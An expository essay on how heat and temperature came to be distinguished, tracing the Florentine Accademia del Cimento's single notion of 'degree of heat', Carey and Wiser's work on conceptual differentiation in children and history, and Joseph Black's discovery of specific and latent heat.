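# The separation of heat from temperature, in the history of science and in children's learning

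## Heat, temperature and what it means not to distinguish them

Heat and temperature are different physical quantities. Temperature is how hot a body is, as measured by a thermometer. The quantity of heat is how much heat a body takes in or gives out as it warms or cools, and it depends on the body's size and material as well as on the change in temperature. Schools now routinely teach the distinction, but it is fairly recent. Thermometers came into use in the early seventeenth century, and for more than a hundred years afterwards their users seem to have worked with one notion where physicists now have two. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black separated heat from temperature in the middle of the eighteenth century. Children and many school students reason with something like the older notion, so psychologists as well as historians have studied it.

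Ordinary speech and the sense of touch do little to help people tell heat from temperature. OpenStax's *1.4 Heat Transfer, Specific Heat, and Calorimetry* points out that people say "the heat was unbearable" where a physicist would say that the temperature was high. Skin responds more to the flow of heat than to temperature. In *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, the physicist Travis Norsen (2010) gives the example of a block of metal and a block of wood left outdoors through a winter night. By morning they are at the same temperature, but the metal feels colder.

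### Quantities that add and quantities that average

Mixing water shows that heat and temperature cannot be the same kind of thing. In *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey (1988) uses the example of two cups of water, one at 80 °F and one at 100 °F. When they are mixed, the water is at 90 °F, not 180 °F. The heat, however, does add up. If the room is at 60 °F and one unit of heat warms one cup of water by one degree, the cooler cup has 20 units more than it would have at room temperature, and the warmer cup has 40. The mixture has all 60 units spread over two cups of water, so it is 30 degrees warmer than the room, at 90 °F.

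Physicists call a quantity extensive if it adds up over the parts of a thing and intensive if it does not. The dictionary of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry defines an extensive quantity as one that is "additive for subsystems" (*extensive quantity*, 2025) and an intensive quantity as one whose magnitude stays the same whatever the extent of the system (*intensive quantity*, 2014). Two bricks weigh twice as much as one but are no denser, so weight is extensive and density is intensive. Quantity of heat is extensive, like weight, and temperature is intensive, like density.

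One formula connects them:

Q = mcΔT

Here Q is the quantity of heat, m the mass of the body, ΔT its change in temperature, and c the specific heat of the material, which is the heat needed to raise a unit mass of it by one degree. Specific heats differ a great deal, and people generally have to measure them because there is no simple way to calculate them. Water's is 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree Celsius (the joule is the standard unit of energy), and iron's is 452. So the final temperature of a mixture is the simple average of the starting temperatures only when equal amounts of the same material are mixed. OpenStax gives the example of a quarter of a litre of water at 20 °C poured into an aluminium pan at 150 °C. The pan weighs twice as much as the water, yet the two settle at 59.1 °C, well below the midpoint of 85 °C, because a kilogram of water needs over four times as much heat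 per degree as a kilogram of aluminium.

Now take a 10-gram iron nail at 500 °C and a tub with 10 kilograms of water at 40 °C, in a room at 20 °C. Counting from room temperature, the nail has 0.010 × 452 × 480, or about 2,170 joules. The tub has 10 × 4,186 × 20, or about 837,000 joules. Which has more heat? If the question is about temperature, the nail wins by 460 degrees. If it is about quantity, the tub wins by a factor of about 386. (Iron's specific heat goes up as the metal gets hotter, so the true figure for the nail is somewhat higher. It would have to be hundreds of times higher to change the answer.)

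Dropping the nail into the tub shows why physics needs both concepts. Heat passes from the nail to the water, even though the water started with far more of it, because the direction of flow depends only on the difference in temperature. Once the two reach the same temperature, the water is about a twentieth of a degree warmer, ignoring any heat lost to steam. The size of that rise depends on how much heat the nail gives up and how much water there is to warm. Someone with only one of the two concepts could explain either the direction of the flow or the size of the rise, but would have trouble explaining both.

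Physicists today reserve the word "heat" for energy transferred from a hotter to a cooler body, which is the definition in IUPAC's *heat*. In this sense, neither the nail nor the tub "has" any heat. Each has internal energy, the total energy of its molecules. Rubbing or stirring can raise internal energy just as heating can, so one can't say how much of the energy now in a body is heat. Eighteenth-century investigators instead treated the quantity of heat as a stock that sat in a body and moved between bodies without any loss in the total. For hot and cold things in an insulated vessel, calculations using either idea give the same results, and the older idea is often easier to use.

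### One concept, two concepts or a missing one

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, remarked in a single line that physics before Black had not differentiated heat from temperature. The remark led Carey to ask what it would be like to have one concept in place of these two. In *Becoming a Cognitive Scientist*, Carey (2022) recalls asking Kuhn how he knew this, and how anyone could have thought with a concept that combined the two. He replied that he did not know, that he was repeating other historians, and that as far as he was aware nobody had seriously looked into it.

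It is hard to tell whether someone distinguishes heat from temperature, because different states of mind can produce the same sentences. Suppose a writer in 1660, or a child in an interview, uses "hot" for everything to do with heat and says that the hotter of two things has more heat in it. The speaker may lack one of the concepts. Perhaps she knows about degrees of hotness but has never thought of heat as coming in amounts. She may instead have both concepts and wrongly believe that the two quantities always rise and fall together. Carey imagines investigators before Black who believed that a fixed amount of heat, added to a fixed mass, always raised the temperature by the same amount. They could have used either quantity as a rough stand-in for the other, and a modern reader might conclude from their writings that they had never distinguished the two. Or the speaker may have an undifferentiated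 concept, a single concept that she uses in place of both.

The number of words people use does not show whether they lack the concept of quantity of heat or have a single undifferentiated concept. In either case, they could manage with only the word "hot". Physicists who know the difference between heat and temperature still complain about "the heat" in July. Having two words does not show that someone distinguishes the concepts either, since people can use two words as synonyms.

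A single experiment may not settle the question either. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, found this problem in the work of the Swiss psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder on children's ideas of size and weight. Some children had told Piaget and Inhelder that popcorn gets heavier when it pops because it gets bigger. A child with no concept of weight might say this, but so might a child who had separate concepts of size and weight and took size to be a reliable sign of weight. Piaget and Inhelder sometimes wrote that such children fused size and weight, and sometimes that the children believed weight to be proportional to volume. Smith and colleagues object that these descriptions are incompatible, since a person needs two concepts to believe that they are proportional. They gave a wider range of tasks to 78 children aged three to nine and concluded that even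 the youngest had distinct concepts of size and weight. The five-to-seven-year-olds did not distinguish weight from density, or "heavy" from "heavy for its size".

Smith and colleagues' test is to look at the role a concept plays in a person's whole theory of the subject. Anyone in the seventeenth century knew that heat makes water boil, which to a modern reader is a fact about quantity of heat, and that some things feel hotter than others, which is closer to temperature. For Smith and colleagues, this knowledge is not enough to show that people had two concepts, because ingredients of a concept become separate concepts only when they play separate roles. Someone with a single concept does not regularly apply one ingredient and not the other to any class of cases. In some cases she uses both at once and unsystematically, which looks like confusion to anyone who has the later concepts. She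 also has no beliefs about how the ingredients are related, because she does not distinguish them. When a concept is missing altogether, not even an ingredient of it appears in her thinking.

By this standard, Black clearly had two concepts. He explained the melting of snow by the amount of heat it takes in, and he spoke of the temperature at which water freezes or boils. He also had laws connecting heat and temperature. The members of a seventeenth-century academy in Florence, who called themselves the Experimenters, had only one concept, "degree of heat", which a modern reader has to interpret sometimes as temperature and sometimes as amount of heat.

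The nail and the tub can serve as a rough test. Someone with no concept of quantity of heat will judge by temperature every time, whatever the size of the tub. Someone who believes that heat and temperature are perfectly correlated can say so, and a measurement that contradicts this will surprise her. Someone with an undifferentiated concept may well say that the nail has more heat because it is hotter, and a minute later that the tub has more heat because it would melt more ice. She will not notice that she has switched from one quantity to another, because she treats them as the same thing.

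Piaget and Inhelder described children's early concepts as vague wholes, different in kind from an adult's. Kuhn, whom Smith and colleagues follow, thought that undifferentiated concepts in the history of science were as orderly as any others in the theories they belonged to, and that confusion began only when people applied them to certain cases in the world. Any concept in use today may turn out to have the same weakness. This matters for comparing children with scientists, because if children's concepts were muddled in a way that scientists' never are, the history of physics would be of little use in understanding how children learn in the classroom.

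### When the old concept disappears

People often draw new distinctions, and most of these leave their existing concepts and beliefs unchanged. Carey gives the example of a two-year-old who does not distinguish collies, German shepherds, cocker spaniels and poodles. When she learns to tell them apart, she will still have the concept of a dog, which covers all four breeds, and she can keep everything she believed about dogs.

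Heat and temperature were separated differently. Modern physics has no general concept that includes both quantity of heat and temperature as varieties. It could not have one, because quantities of heat add up when two cups of water are poured into one bowl but temperatures do not, and nothing can do both. After Black, the old concept was no longer needed. Differentiation here means this kind of replacement, in which two or more distinct concepts replace an undifferentiated one that has no place in the later theory.

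Carey's daughter Eliza gave an everyday example at the age of three years and eight months. She thought it funny that statues "aren't alive but you can still see them", since her grandfather was dead and she could not see him. Her mother explained that chairs and tables are never alive and so cannot die. Eliza agreed, and added that you can still see them too. Adults distinguish what has died from what was never alive, but Eliza had a single concept, "not alive", for both, so statues puzzled her.

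Eliza's remark was more than a mistake about statues, because conceptual change differs from a change of belief. A person who learns that whales are mammals revises a belief but may keep the same concepts, whereas in conceptual change the concepts themselves change. Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, gives the example of preschool children who insist that cars are alive. These children probably lack an adult's concept of life, rather than having that concept and being misinformed about cars. Differentiation is one form of conceptual change. In another, concepts merge, as when Galileo combined Aristotle's natural and violent motion into a single concept of motion. A concept can also change its type. Weight, for example, was considered a property of a single object until Newton made it a relation between objects.

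Such changes tend to come in groups because scientific concepts are defined in terms of one another. A calorie is the heat that raises one gram of water by one degree Celsius, so nobody can acquire that unit of heat without a concept of temperature. According to *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011), learners acquire the members of such a group together, and the beliefs that make up the new theory cannot be stated in the concepts of the old one, or vice versa. Kuhn called this relation local incommensurability, meaning that a connected group of terms in one theory has no translation in the other, though the two share most of their vocabulary. Looking back on what he and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend had each claimed in 1962, Kuhn (1983) wrote in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that one theory's vocabulary could not define all of the other's terms. Many terms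 do carry over, including the Experimenters' words for water, glass and ice. The word "local" has struck many readers as a later retreat on Kuhn's part, but McDowell (2025) argues that he meant the thesis locally from the start.

Norsen disputes that concepts break with the past in this way. He argues that "temperature" has kept its meaning through two great changes in physics, the theory that heat is the motion of molecules and Ludwig Boltzmann's account of entropy, even though physicists redefined the term each time. He may well be right, but this threatens Kuhn and Carey's view less than it seems to. Norsen also holds that forming the concept of temperature probably required people to distinguish it from heat, and he dates that work from Francis Bacon in 1620 to Black in the middle of the 1700s. The Experimenters worked within this period, before either of the changes he discusses. It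 is still disputed whether investigators in the 1660s had an immature concept of temperature or a different concept that temperature later displaced, and only a close look at how they used their thermometers could settle that.

Anyone explaining such a concept to people who lack it can either translate it or teach it. A historian may want modern readers to follow the Experimenters on degrees of heat, and a teacher may want students to grasp quantity of heat when they have no concept that matches it. They can translate by replacing the unfamiliar term with "heat" or "temperature" as each sentence seems to need, though Carey, following Kuhn, holds that the result will not make sense as a whole. Or they can teach the concept first, as one teaches a foreign word that has no equivalent in the students' language, and then let people reason with it.

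## The single notion of heat in the Florentine academy

The Experimenters were the first group to study heat and cold systematically. They met in Florence from 1657 to 1667 as the Accademia del Cimento, or Academy of Experiment, under two Medici brothers, Prince Leopold and Grand Duke Ferdinand II of Tuscany, who also took part in the work. In 1667 they published some of their results as the *Saggi di naturali esperienze*. Richard Waller, a fellow of the Royal Society in London, published an English translation, *Essays of Natural Experiments*, in 1684. The book covers air pressure, magnets, amber, sound and light. According to Cabinet's *Instruments*, a guide from the University of Oxford, three of the book's twelve sets of experiments deal with cooling and the effects of heat and cold.

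Earlier thermometers held air and were often open at one end, so they responded to atmospheric pressure as well as to warmth. Ferdinand avoided this by sealing a liquid in glass (David Fenby, *Heat: Its Measurement from Galileo to Lavoisier*, IUPAC, 1987). The academy's usual thermometer was a glass bulb with a long neck, partly filled with spirit of wine (distilled alcohol) and sealed with a flame. Enamel beads along the neck marked the degrees. On a 100-degree thermometer, snow or ice brought the spirit down to about 20, and the midsummer sun raised it to about 80. On the smaller 50-degree model, the same sun raised it to about 40. A larger model had 300 degrees.

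These degrees were divisions of a particular glass tube, and glassblowers could make two tubes match only through practice. The Grand Duke's glassblower used to say he could make any number of 50-degree thermometers that agreed. Thermometers with 100 degrees were harder to match, and in those with 300 the smallest error in the bulb or neck showed.

### Sources and recipients

The Experimenters wrote in their preface that their only aim was to do experiments and report them, and that any speculation in the book was an individual member's opinion. Readers therefore have to infer their theory of heat from what they did. The psychologists Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey tried to do this in a 1983 chapter, "When Heat and Temperature Were One", and called the result the source-recipient theory.

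In this theory, some bodies are sources of heat or cold, and they act on other bodies, which are passive recipients. Fire and the sun are sources of heat, and ice is a source of cold. Sources vary in strength, which shows in their effects on recipients, which expand or contract, melt or freeze. The action runs one way, and the theory lacks the balance found in later physics, where a hot body that warms a cold one loses exactly the heat that the cold one gains.

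The academy's experiments on freezing fit this pattern well. The Experimenters filled a glass bulb with water up into its long, graduated neck, packed the bulb in ice and salt, and watched the level. In one run with spring water it stood at 142 degrees of the neck, jumped briefly to 143½, sank to 120, rested there, crept up to 130, and then shot to 166 as the water froze. They wanted to see the moment of freezing, so they lifted the bulb out of the ice when the level was half a degree short of the sudden rise. The water was still clear and liquid. Then it turned to ice in an instant, with no ice around it. They put this down to the "Impression of cold" which the water had already received and which was still acting. (A physicist would now say that the water was supercooled, meaning that it was still liquid below its freezing point.)

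The Accademia del Cimento also recorded the reading of a thermometer at each stage, placing it in the ice beside the bulb rather than in the water. The Academy admitted that these readings were of little use, because the ice was lumpy and the salt uneven, and nobody could apply "an equal Proportion of cold" to the bulb and the thermometer. This complaint would make sense if the thermometer was a second recipient, exposed to the same source as the bulb, whose reading showed how strongly the source was acting. It would be odd if the thermometer was there to take the temperature of the water.

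Cold looked like an agent in its own right partly because freezing was so forceful. Freezing water burst brass balls and stretched a gold one, which the Experimenters found had grown with each freezing by testing it against a close-fitting ring. To measure the force, they shaved thin layers off a thick brass ball until freezing could just break it. They planned to find the dead weight that would split a brass ring of the same thickness, but gave up because their castings had flaws. Chemicals also seemed to come in opposites. Oil of vitriol (sulphuric acid) heated every liquid they mixed with it except oil and strong spirits, and sal ammoniac (ammonium chloride) cooled every liquid with the same exceptions.

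The academy treated the nature of cold as an open question. Cold might be a real thing that resided in air, water or ice, or it might be only the "Total Privation" of heat. In one test, members sealed two similar glass vials, left one in ice and the other in hot water, and then broke off their necks under water. Air bubbled strongly out of the hot vial, as if something had got in through the glass. The cold vial should have done the same if atoms of cold had entered it, but it sucked water in. In another test, they set a concave mirror before 500 pounds of ice with a thermometer at the focus. The spirit in the thermometer fell, and it rose again when they covered the mirror, as it would if cold came off the ice in rays. They declined to conclude that it did, because they had not made all the trials needed to rule out other causes.

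### What the theory left out

A source-recipient theory makes it natural to compare the strengths of sources, and the Experimenters did this carefully. To find out whether nitre (saltpetre) or sal ammoniac makes ice colder, they packed equal quantities of crushed ice around two similar vessels of the same water. They added nitre to the ice around one vessel and as much sal ammoniac to the ice around the other. A thermometer in the water of each vessel started at 20 degrees. By the time the one in the nitre vessel had fallen to 7½, the other stood at 5 and its water had begun to freeze.

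The result depends on both how cold each mixture was and how fast it drew heat out of the water. A later physicist would measure the two separately, but the Experimenters had no need to, because they had made the amounts equal and were asking only which salt was more powerful. They evidently knew that amounts matter, but an experiment that holds amounts constant can't show how heat depends on them.

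They came closer when they investigated why rose-water took about twelve and a half minutes to freeze the first time and twenty-one the second. To find out whether the first freezing had changed the liquid or the ice, they froze orange-flower water twice, using fresh ice and salt the second time. Both freezings took about fifteen minutes, so they concluded that the used ice had slowed the rose-water's second freezing because it was "much dissolved, and weakened". This was good experimental reasoning, and it shows that they did not think of sources as inexhaustible. But they attributed the weakening to the ice's melting and mixing with the salt. They did not suggest that the rose-water had given the ice something, or ask how much ice melts in freezing a given weight of water.

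Another near miss came from a test of antiperistasis, the Aristotelian doctrine that a quality grows stronger when its opposite surrounds it. If the doctrine were true, ice should briefly become colder in hot surroundings. The Experimenters filled a lead vessel with powdered ice, waited for a thermometer in it to settle at 13½ degrees, and plunged the vessel into boiling water. However often they tried, the reading did not change, so the ice had not become colder. But the reading had not risen either, even though boiling water was heating the vessel, and Black later argued for latent heat from facts of this kind. The Experimenters remarked only that ice lets the surrounding quality through less easily than water does.

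### The case for a single concept

Carey, summing up the 1983 chapter five years later, bases the case for a single notion on the academy's use of "degree of heat", which had both causal strength, now assigned to quantity of heat, and intensity, now assigned to temperature. The Experimenters did not measure the two separately and, unlike Black, did not look for a relation between them. When they connected heat with expansion and other mechanical effects, they used a single variable. If they had distinguished the two but believed them perfectly correlated, their work should show some sign of both.

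This argument is partly an argument from silence, based on a short book. Museo Galileo's *Saggi di naturali esperienze* describes the published experiments as a tiny portion of the academy's research, and Giannini (2024), in *Vehicles of Knowledge*, mentions diaries that cover over a thousand experiments. Carey's better evidence is positive and comes from experiments such as the comparison of salts, in which the experimenters used one number for the power of a source where later physics would need two.

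The computer scientist John McCarthy was not convinced that anyone could work this way. Carey had sent him the chapter, and he was interested in it because he wanted to write programs that could reason with confused concepts. Wiser and Carey had written that, so long as only one substance was involved, it made no difference whether people thought that heat was exchanged in a mixture, or temperature, or something with the properties of both. McCarthy (1983) replied in a letter that this cannot be right once the amounts vary. Suppose someone pours one cup of water at 40 degrees into nine cups at 90:

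(1 × 40 + 9 × 90) ÷ 10 = 85

Calculating 85 requires the amounts as well as the two temperatures, and multiplying an amount by a temperature already gives a quantity that can be added. McCarthy went on to say that common sense tells us a little cold water hardly changes the temperature of a lot of hot water, and asked, "How then did they manage to remain confused?"

McCarthy is right about the arithmetic, but a single concept can account for the common-sense fact, because a small quantity of cold water is simply a weak source of cold. The single concept fails only when somebody wants to predict the temperature of the mixture. The Experimenters did mix hot and cold water for a practical purpose. To calibrate one type of thermometer when the room was not warm enough, they recommended a bath warmed by gradually pouring in boiling water. But the contents of the *Saggi* list no experiment in which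 they mixed measured amounts and compared the temperatures before and after. Such experiments became common in the eighteenth century, according to Fenby, often as a way of checking thermometers. So one answer to McCarthy is that the Experimenters stayed confused because they never asked what temperature a mixture would reach, which would have exposed the confusion.

### Molten tin and a thermometer in the sun

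Some of the academy's experiments look, at first sight, like calorimetry, the measurement of quantities of heat. Fenby reports three from 1667 that the academy left out of the *Saggi*, and he calls them the first calorimetric measurements he knows of. In the first, the Experimenters added molten tin to water and measured the rise in temperature. They did much the same with iron hot enough to ignite sulphur. In the third, they stood a jar of concentrated nitric acid in a larger jar of water, added tin filings to the acid, and measured how much the water had warmed when the reaction was over. Chemists later measured heat in both ways, by adding a hot substance to water and by surrounding a reaction with water.

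The stated purpose of the first experiment, however, was to determine "the degree of heat that keeps tin melted". To a modern reader that is a temperature, the melting point of tin. What the water registers is something else. In modern terms, if *m* stands for mass and *c* for specific heat, and the final temperature is T,

m(water) × c(water) × (T − starting temperature of the water) = m(tin) × [L + c(tin) × (melting point − T)]

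where L is the heat that a unit mass of tin gives up as it solidifies. The left side is the heat that the water gains and the right side is the heat that the tin loses. With modern values, 100 grams of tin just at its melting point of 232 °C will warm a kilogram of water at 20 °C by about two and a half degrees. Use 200 grams and the rise is about five degrees, though the tin is no hotter than before. More than half of this heat comes from the tin's solidifying, which a list of temperatures would leave out altogether.

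The molten tin experiment is fairly good evidence for Wiser and Carey, although it is the one that looks most like a counterexample. An alcohol thermometer could not survive in molten tin, so someone who understood the difference between heat and temperature might well have used water as an intermediary. But that person would have had to correct for the weights of the tin and water and for the specific heats of different metals, and Fenby's account mentions no such correction. Without it, the Experimenters were answering a question about temperature by measuring a quantity of heat, as one would expect from people who used a single concept for both. A notebook page showing that they doubled the tin and corrected for it would change this conclusion.

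The remark about sunlight is harder to explain away. The Experimenters noticed that a thermometer left in the sun rises for a while and then stops, and they reasoned that "it is getting just as much heat as is escaping". Fenby reads this as an early allusion to the conservation of heat. The remark certainly treats heat as a quantity, since it equates two amounts. It also describes the thermometer as losing heat while gaining it, which doesn't fit the picture of a body that only receives heat. The academy also weighed hot and cold bodies to see whether heat, which they took to be a substance, had weight. In the *Saggi*'s account, a heated steel wire seemed lighter than a cold one that had balanced it, and a glowing coal held near the cold wire soon restored the balance. Some members could not see how heating alone would change a metal's weight, and suspected that the air was responsible.

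So the Experimenters did sometimes think of heat as a substance that there could be more or less of. This is consistent with Wiser and Carey's view, because an undifferentiated concept has ingredients of both later ones. But their view may be consistent with anything the academy wrote. If talk of amounts counts as the quantity ingredient and talk of degrees as the temperature ingredient, no remark in the academy's papers could count against the claim. A practice could, such as measuring the amount of heat in bodies of different sizes at the same temperature. The sunlight remark is a one-line explanation of why a thermometer had stopped moving, and by Fenby's account the academy drew no measurement from it. The remark does suggest that the source-recipient theory was looser than its name implies, and that the Experimenters dropped one-way action when a particular case needed a better explanation.

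### A divided academy and an older meaning of temperature

The phrase "the Experimenters' theory" also overstates the academy's unity. Its unpublished letters and manuscripts show that two members held Aristotelian beliefs about heat and cold, while others, including Prince Leopold, wanted mechanical explanations. Giovanni Alfonso Borelli, one of the mechanists, held that cold was only the absence of hot atoms. For him, ice could not be a source of cold in the full sense, though the *Saggi* left that question open.

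Several of the published experiments were part of this quarrel between Aristotelians and mechanists. When a bulb first touched ice, the water level in it jumped slightly. Aristotelians explained this as antiperistasis, in which the water reacted to its opposite. The mechanists thought that the cold had shrunk the glass before it reached the water. They explained the dip in level in hot water by particles of fire, which wedged into the pores of the glass and enlarged the vessel. To decide the matter, the Experimenters put tiny hollow beads of coloured glass in the water, so finely balanced that the slightest change in its density would make them rise or sink. The level jumped but the beads did not move, which indicated that the vessel had changed size rather than the water.

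If the members chose experiments to defeat one another's philosophies, they may have failed to mix measured amounts of water because the result would not have affected their dispute. The absence of that experiment would then be weak evidence that they lacked the concepts of heat and temperature. On the other hand, the dispute was about what heat and cold are made of, and neither side's position required anyone to distinguish how hot a body is from how much heat it has.

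The thermometer does not seem to have given its first users the modern concept of temperature. In 1654 and 1655, before the academy began, the Jesuit Luigi Antinori sent Florentine thermometers to Parma, Bologna, Milan, Innsbruck and Warsaw, where observers recorded several readings a day in tables. The observer in Parma described his two thermometers as instruments for measuring "the variations of heat and cold". The *Saggi* also introduces thermometers as a way to detect changes in the air that come from heat and cold, which Giannini takes as support for John McCaskey's 2020 study of the concept of temperature.

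The history of the word "temperature" supports this. In the seventeenth century "temperature" and "temperament" usually meant a blend or balance, whether of metals in an alloy or of hot and cold in the weather. In Waller's translation, the water in a bulb returns to "the same Temperament of Heat and Cold". Well into the eighteenth century, people reporting a hard frost gave the height of the liquid in the thermometer and did not call it a temperature. By the 1750s, French writers were speaking of a temperature of so many degrees. Fahrenheit's reliable thermometers seem to have contributed more to this change than the invention of the thermometer did.

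If that is right, "degree of heat" meant the balance between two opposites, either of which could shift it, rather than modern temperature with some quantity of heat mixed in. This fits Kuhn's and Carey's view that the old concept was different in kind somewhat better than it fits Norsen's view that people in the 1660s were partway to forming the concept of temperature.

Degrees of heat were older than the thermometer. Physicians in the tradition of Galen had long graded heat and cold by degrees, and medieval philosophers, notably a group at Merton College, Oxford, had studied how qualities can vary in quantity. Johannis Hasler of Berne drew up a table for working out a person's natural degree of heat from age, season and latitude, before any instrument could check it. The table set nine degrees alongside Galen's. Both Galen's degrees and Hasler's graded only the intensity of heat. A physician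 could use them to say that one patient was hotter than another, but not that a large patient held more heat than a small one who was equally hot.

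## How Joseph Black separated the quantity of heat from its intensity

In the early eighteenth century, people using thermometers found that iron, wood, wool, feathers and water all give the same reading after standing long enough in a room without fire or sunlight, even though some feel colder than others. Herman Boerhaave, a professor of medicine and chemistry at Leiden, concluded that equal volumes of these materials must hold equal quantities of heat. Pieter van Musschenbroek, another Dutch professor, agreed, and wrote that a cubic foot of gold has as much fire in it as a cubic foot of air or feathers.

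Joseph Black thought this hasty. In lecture extracts reprinted by Le Moyne College, he objects that it confuses the quantity of heat in a body with "its general strength or intensity". A thermometer shows only the intensity. Equal readings show that the bodies have stopped exchanging heat, but not how much heat each one holds.

Black (1728–1799) lectured on heat at Glasgow from 1757 and at Edinburgh from 1766, but he never published his work on it. His former student John Robison put together Black's *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry* from sparse notes, and it came out in 1803. Encyclopedia.com's biography, *Black, Joseph*, warns that the language may sometimes be Robison's. The distinction between the quantity and intensity of heat is Black's, because a student wrote down from his lectures that two pounds of water hold twice as much heat as one pound when a thermometer gives the same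 reading in both.

Black also took a position on cold, which the Florentine academy had left as an open question. He could point to the sun and fires as sources of heat, but he knew of no source of cold except the sun's absence or winds from places where the sun is weak. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has just been in cold water and cold to one that has been in hot water, so the feeling of cold does not show that anything has entered the hand. Black concluded that coldness is "only the absence or deficiency of heat". This made it possible to treat the heat one body loses as heat that another can gain. If cold were a second agent, a cooling body might have lost heat or gained cold, and there would be no single total to follow.

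### Mercury and water

In his own textbook, Boerhaave reported an experiment that refuted him. At his request, the instrument maker Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit had mixed mercury with water at a different temperature and measured the temperature of the mixture. The mercury had less effect than the same volume of water would have had. Fahrenheit needed three parts of mercury to two of water by volume to get a mixture halfway between the two starting temperatures. If heat were distributed by weight, the mercury would have had a much greater effect, because it is more than 13 times as dense as water.

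Black turned this proportion into an example for his students. Suppose that a measure of water is at 100 degrees and an equal measure of mercury is at 150. If both were water, the mixture would settle at 125. With mercury it settles at 120, so the mercury has cooled by 30 degrees while the water has warmed by only 20. Black took it that the water had gained exactly the heat that the mercury had lost:

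capacity of mercury × 30 = capacity of water × 20

Mercury has two-thirds of the capacity for heat of an equal volume of water. If the water starts at 150 degrees and the mercury at 100, the mixture settles at 130. The water loses 20 degrees and the mercury gains 30, which gives the same ratio.

These results are hard to explain if degrees are the heat itself. In the first mixture the mercury loses 30 degrees and the water gains only 20, so 10 would have vanished. In the second, 10 would have appeared from nowhere. When unequal amounts of hot and cold water are mixed, the loss and the gain are equal once each change in degrees is multiplied by the amount of water. With mercury and water, multiplying by volume or by weight does not make them equal. Black kept the assumption that heat passes from body to body without loss, but gave up the assumption that degrees multiplied by volume or weight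 would measure it. Each material needed its own number, and he knew of no principle for calculating it. Black called this number the body's capacity for heat. The name "specific heat" came later, with a table that J. H. de Magellan published in 1780.

Black's figures of 150, 100 and 120 were an illustration, and Fahrenheit's three-to-two proportion was not very accurate. By modern values, mercury has about 0.45 times the heat capacity of an equal volume of water, and the mixture would settle at about 116 degrees. Black's argument requires only that the result differ from 125, so the correction strengthens it by widening the difference.

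Black found it "very surprising" that Boerhaave had concluded from this experiment that heat spreads itself according to volume. Arithmetic makes the conclusion less surprising. If heat were distributed by weight, Black's mixture would settle at about 147 degrees, and if by volume, at 125. The figure of 120 is much closer to the second. Boerhaave seems to have chosen the closer of the two rules without considering that a material's share of heat might follow neither its weight nor its volume.

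Black found support in experiments by George Martine, a Scottish doctor who published essays on heat between 1738 and 1740. Martine put equal volumes of water and mercury in similar glass vessels, at the same distance from a fire, with a thermometer in each. By the common theory, the dense mercury should have taken 13 or 14 times as long to warm as the water. Instead it warmed almost twice as fast, and it also cooled faster in a stream of cold air. Black explained that the fire had given both liquids the same heat in the same time, and that the mercury needed less heat for each degree. Mercury should warm about 2.2 times as fast as water according to modern heat capacities, and 1.5 times as fast according to Fahrenheit's proportion, so Martine's result was probably the better measurement.

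Martine was a careful experimenter and had the right data, but around 1740 he was still using "quantity of heat" for what his thermometers showed. Fenby, in his IUPAC survey, quotes him as saying that water should, by the common theory, gain or lose "a given quantity of heat" much sooner than mercury, and that he found it about twice as slow. Martine had observed how quickly each liquid changed by a given number of degrees. In Black's terms his sentence is false, because the two liquids gained equal quantities of heat in equal times.

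### Heat that does not warm

According to Black's biography, he discovered latent heat before specific heat. Many people assume the reverse, and textbooks usually present specific heat first. His clue to latent heat was another of Fahrenheit's observations in Boerhaave's textbook. Fahrenheit had removed the air from some water, sealed it in small glass globes, and left the globes out in frosty weather until they were six or seven degrees below the freezing point. The water stayed liquid. When he shook the globes a little, ice formed at once, and the temperature rose to 32 °F.

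The water had become warmer by freezing, although nothing hotter had touched it. In about 1754 Black asked in a notebook, "Is not this the heat that is unnecessary to ice?" He thought that liquid water holds heat that ice does not need, and that this heat comes out when the water freezes. (The Experimenters had watched water freeze suddenly in the same way, but their thermometer was in the ice outside the bulb.) Black also knew that only a small part of such water freezes at once, which his later measurements explain. Freezing a pound of water releases enough heat to warm a pound of water by about 140 degrees, so if the water is seven degrees below the freezing point, about a twentieth of it has to freeze to bring the whole up to that point.

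Black used the slowness of thaws to argue against the accepted view that a solid at its melting point needs only a little more heat to melt completely. If that were true, he said, whole fields of snow would turn to water within minutes of reaching the melting point, and the floods would sweep everything away. But snow can lie melting on a mountain all summer, and a thatched ice-house keeps some of its ice until autumn. Williams (2012), in *Joseph Black and Latent Heat*, likens the argument to Sherlock Holmes's inference from a dog that did not bark.

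Black also argued that heat enters melting ice quickly, so a slow supply of heat could not explain why ice melts slowly. Ice quickly chills a hand that touches it. If a lump hangs by a thread in a warm room, a stream of cold air sinks from it constantly, because the surrounding air keeps losing heat to the ice. Yet the water that drips off is no warmer than the ice was. A great deal of heat enters the ice, and the only effect is to melt it. Black called this heat latent, meaning hidden. He reasoned in the same way about boiling. A whole kettleful of water would explode like gunpowder if, at its boiling point, it needed only a little more heat to become steam.

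Latent heat separates the two concepts more sharply than specific heat does. The mercury experiment still allows heat to be calculated by multiplying the change in temperature by a factor that differs for each material. This fails for melting ice, because its temperature doesn't change and any factor would give zero heat. Anyone who says that the ice has received heat must therefore mean something by "heat" that a thermometer does not show.

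Black reached this view largely by reading and by thinking about familiar facts. He may have been teaching it as early as 1757 or 1758, before his first experiments on heat in 1760. Boerhaave had read the same reports by Fahrenheit, and everyone had seen snow melt, so these observations alone were not enough to lead people to the distinction.

### Measuring heat without a heat meter

No instrument measured the quantity of heat as a thermometer measured temperature, so Black used a clock. If a body takes in heat at a steady rate, the heat it receives is proportional to the time. Black had already used time in this way when he told his students that two pounds of water hold twice as much heat as one, since they take twice as long to warm. He may have taken the idea from Isaac Newton, who in 1701 used rates of cooling to estimate temperatures too high for his thermometer.

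Black planned the ice experiment in the summer of 1761 and had to wait for winter to do it. That December, in a large hall next to his rooms at Glasgow, he set out equal weights of ice and ice-cold water and timed how quickly the air warmed them. In the round figures that Fenby gives, the water warmed by 14 °F an hour and the ice took 10 hours to melt:

14 °F per hour × 10 hours = 140 °F

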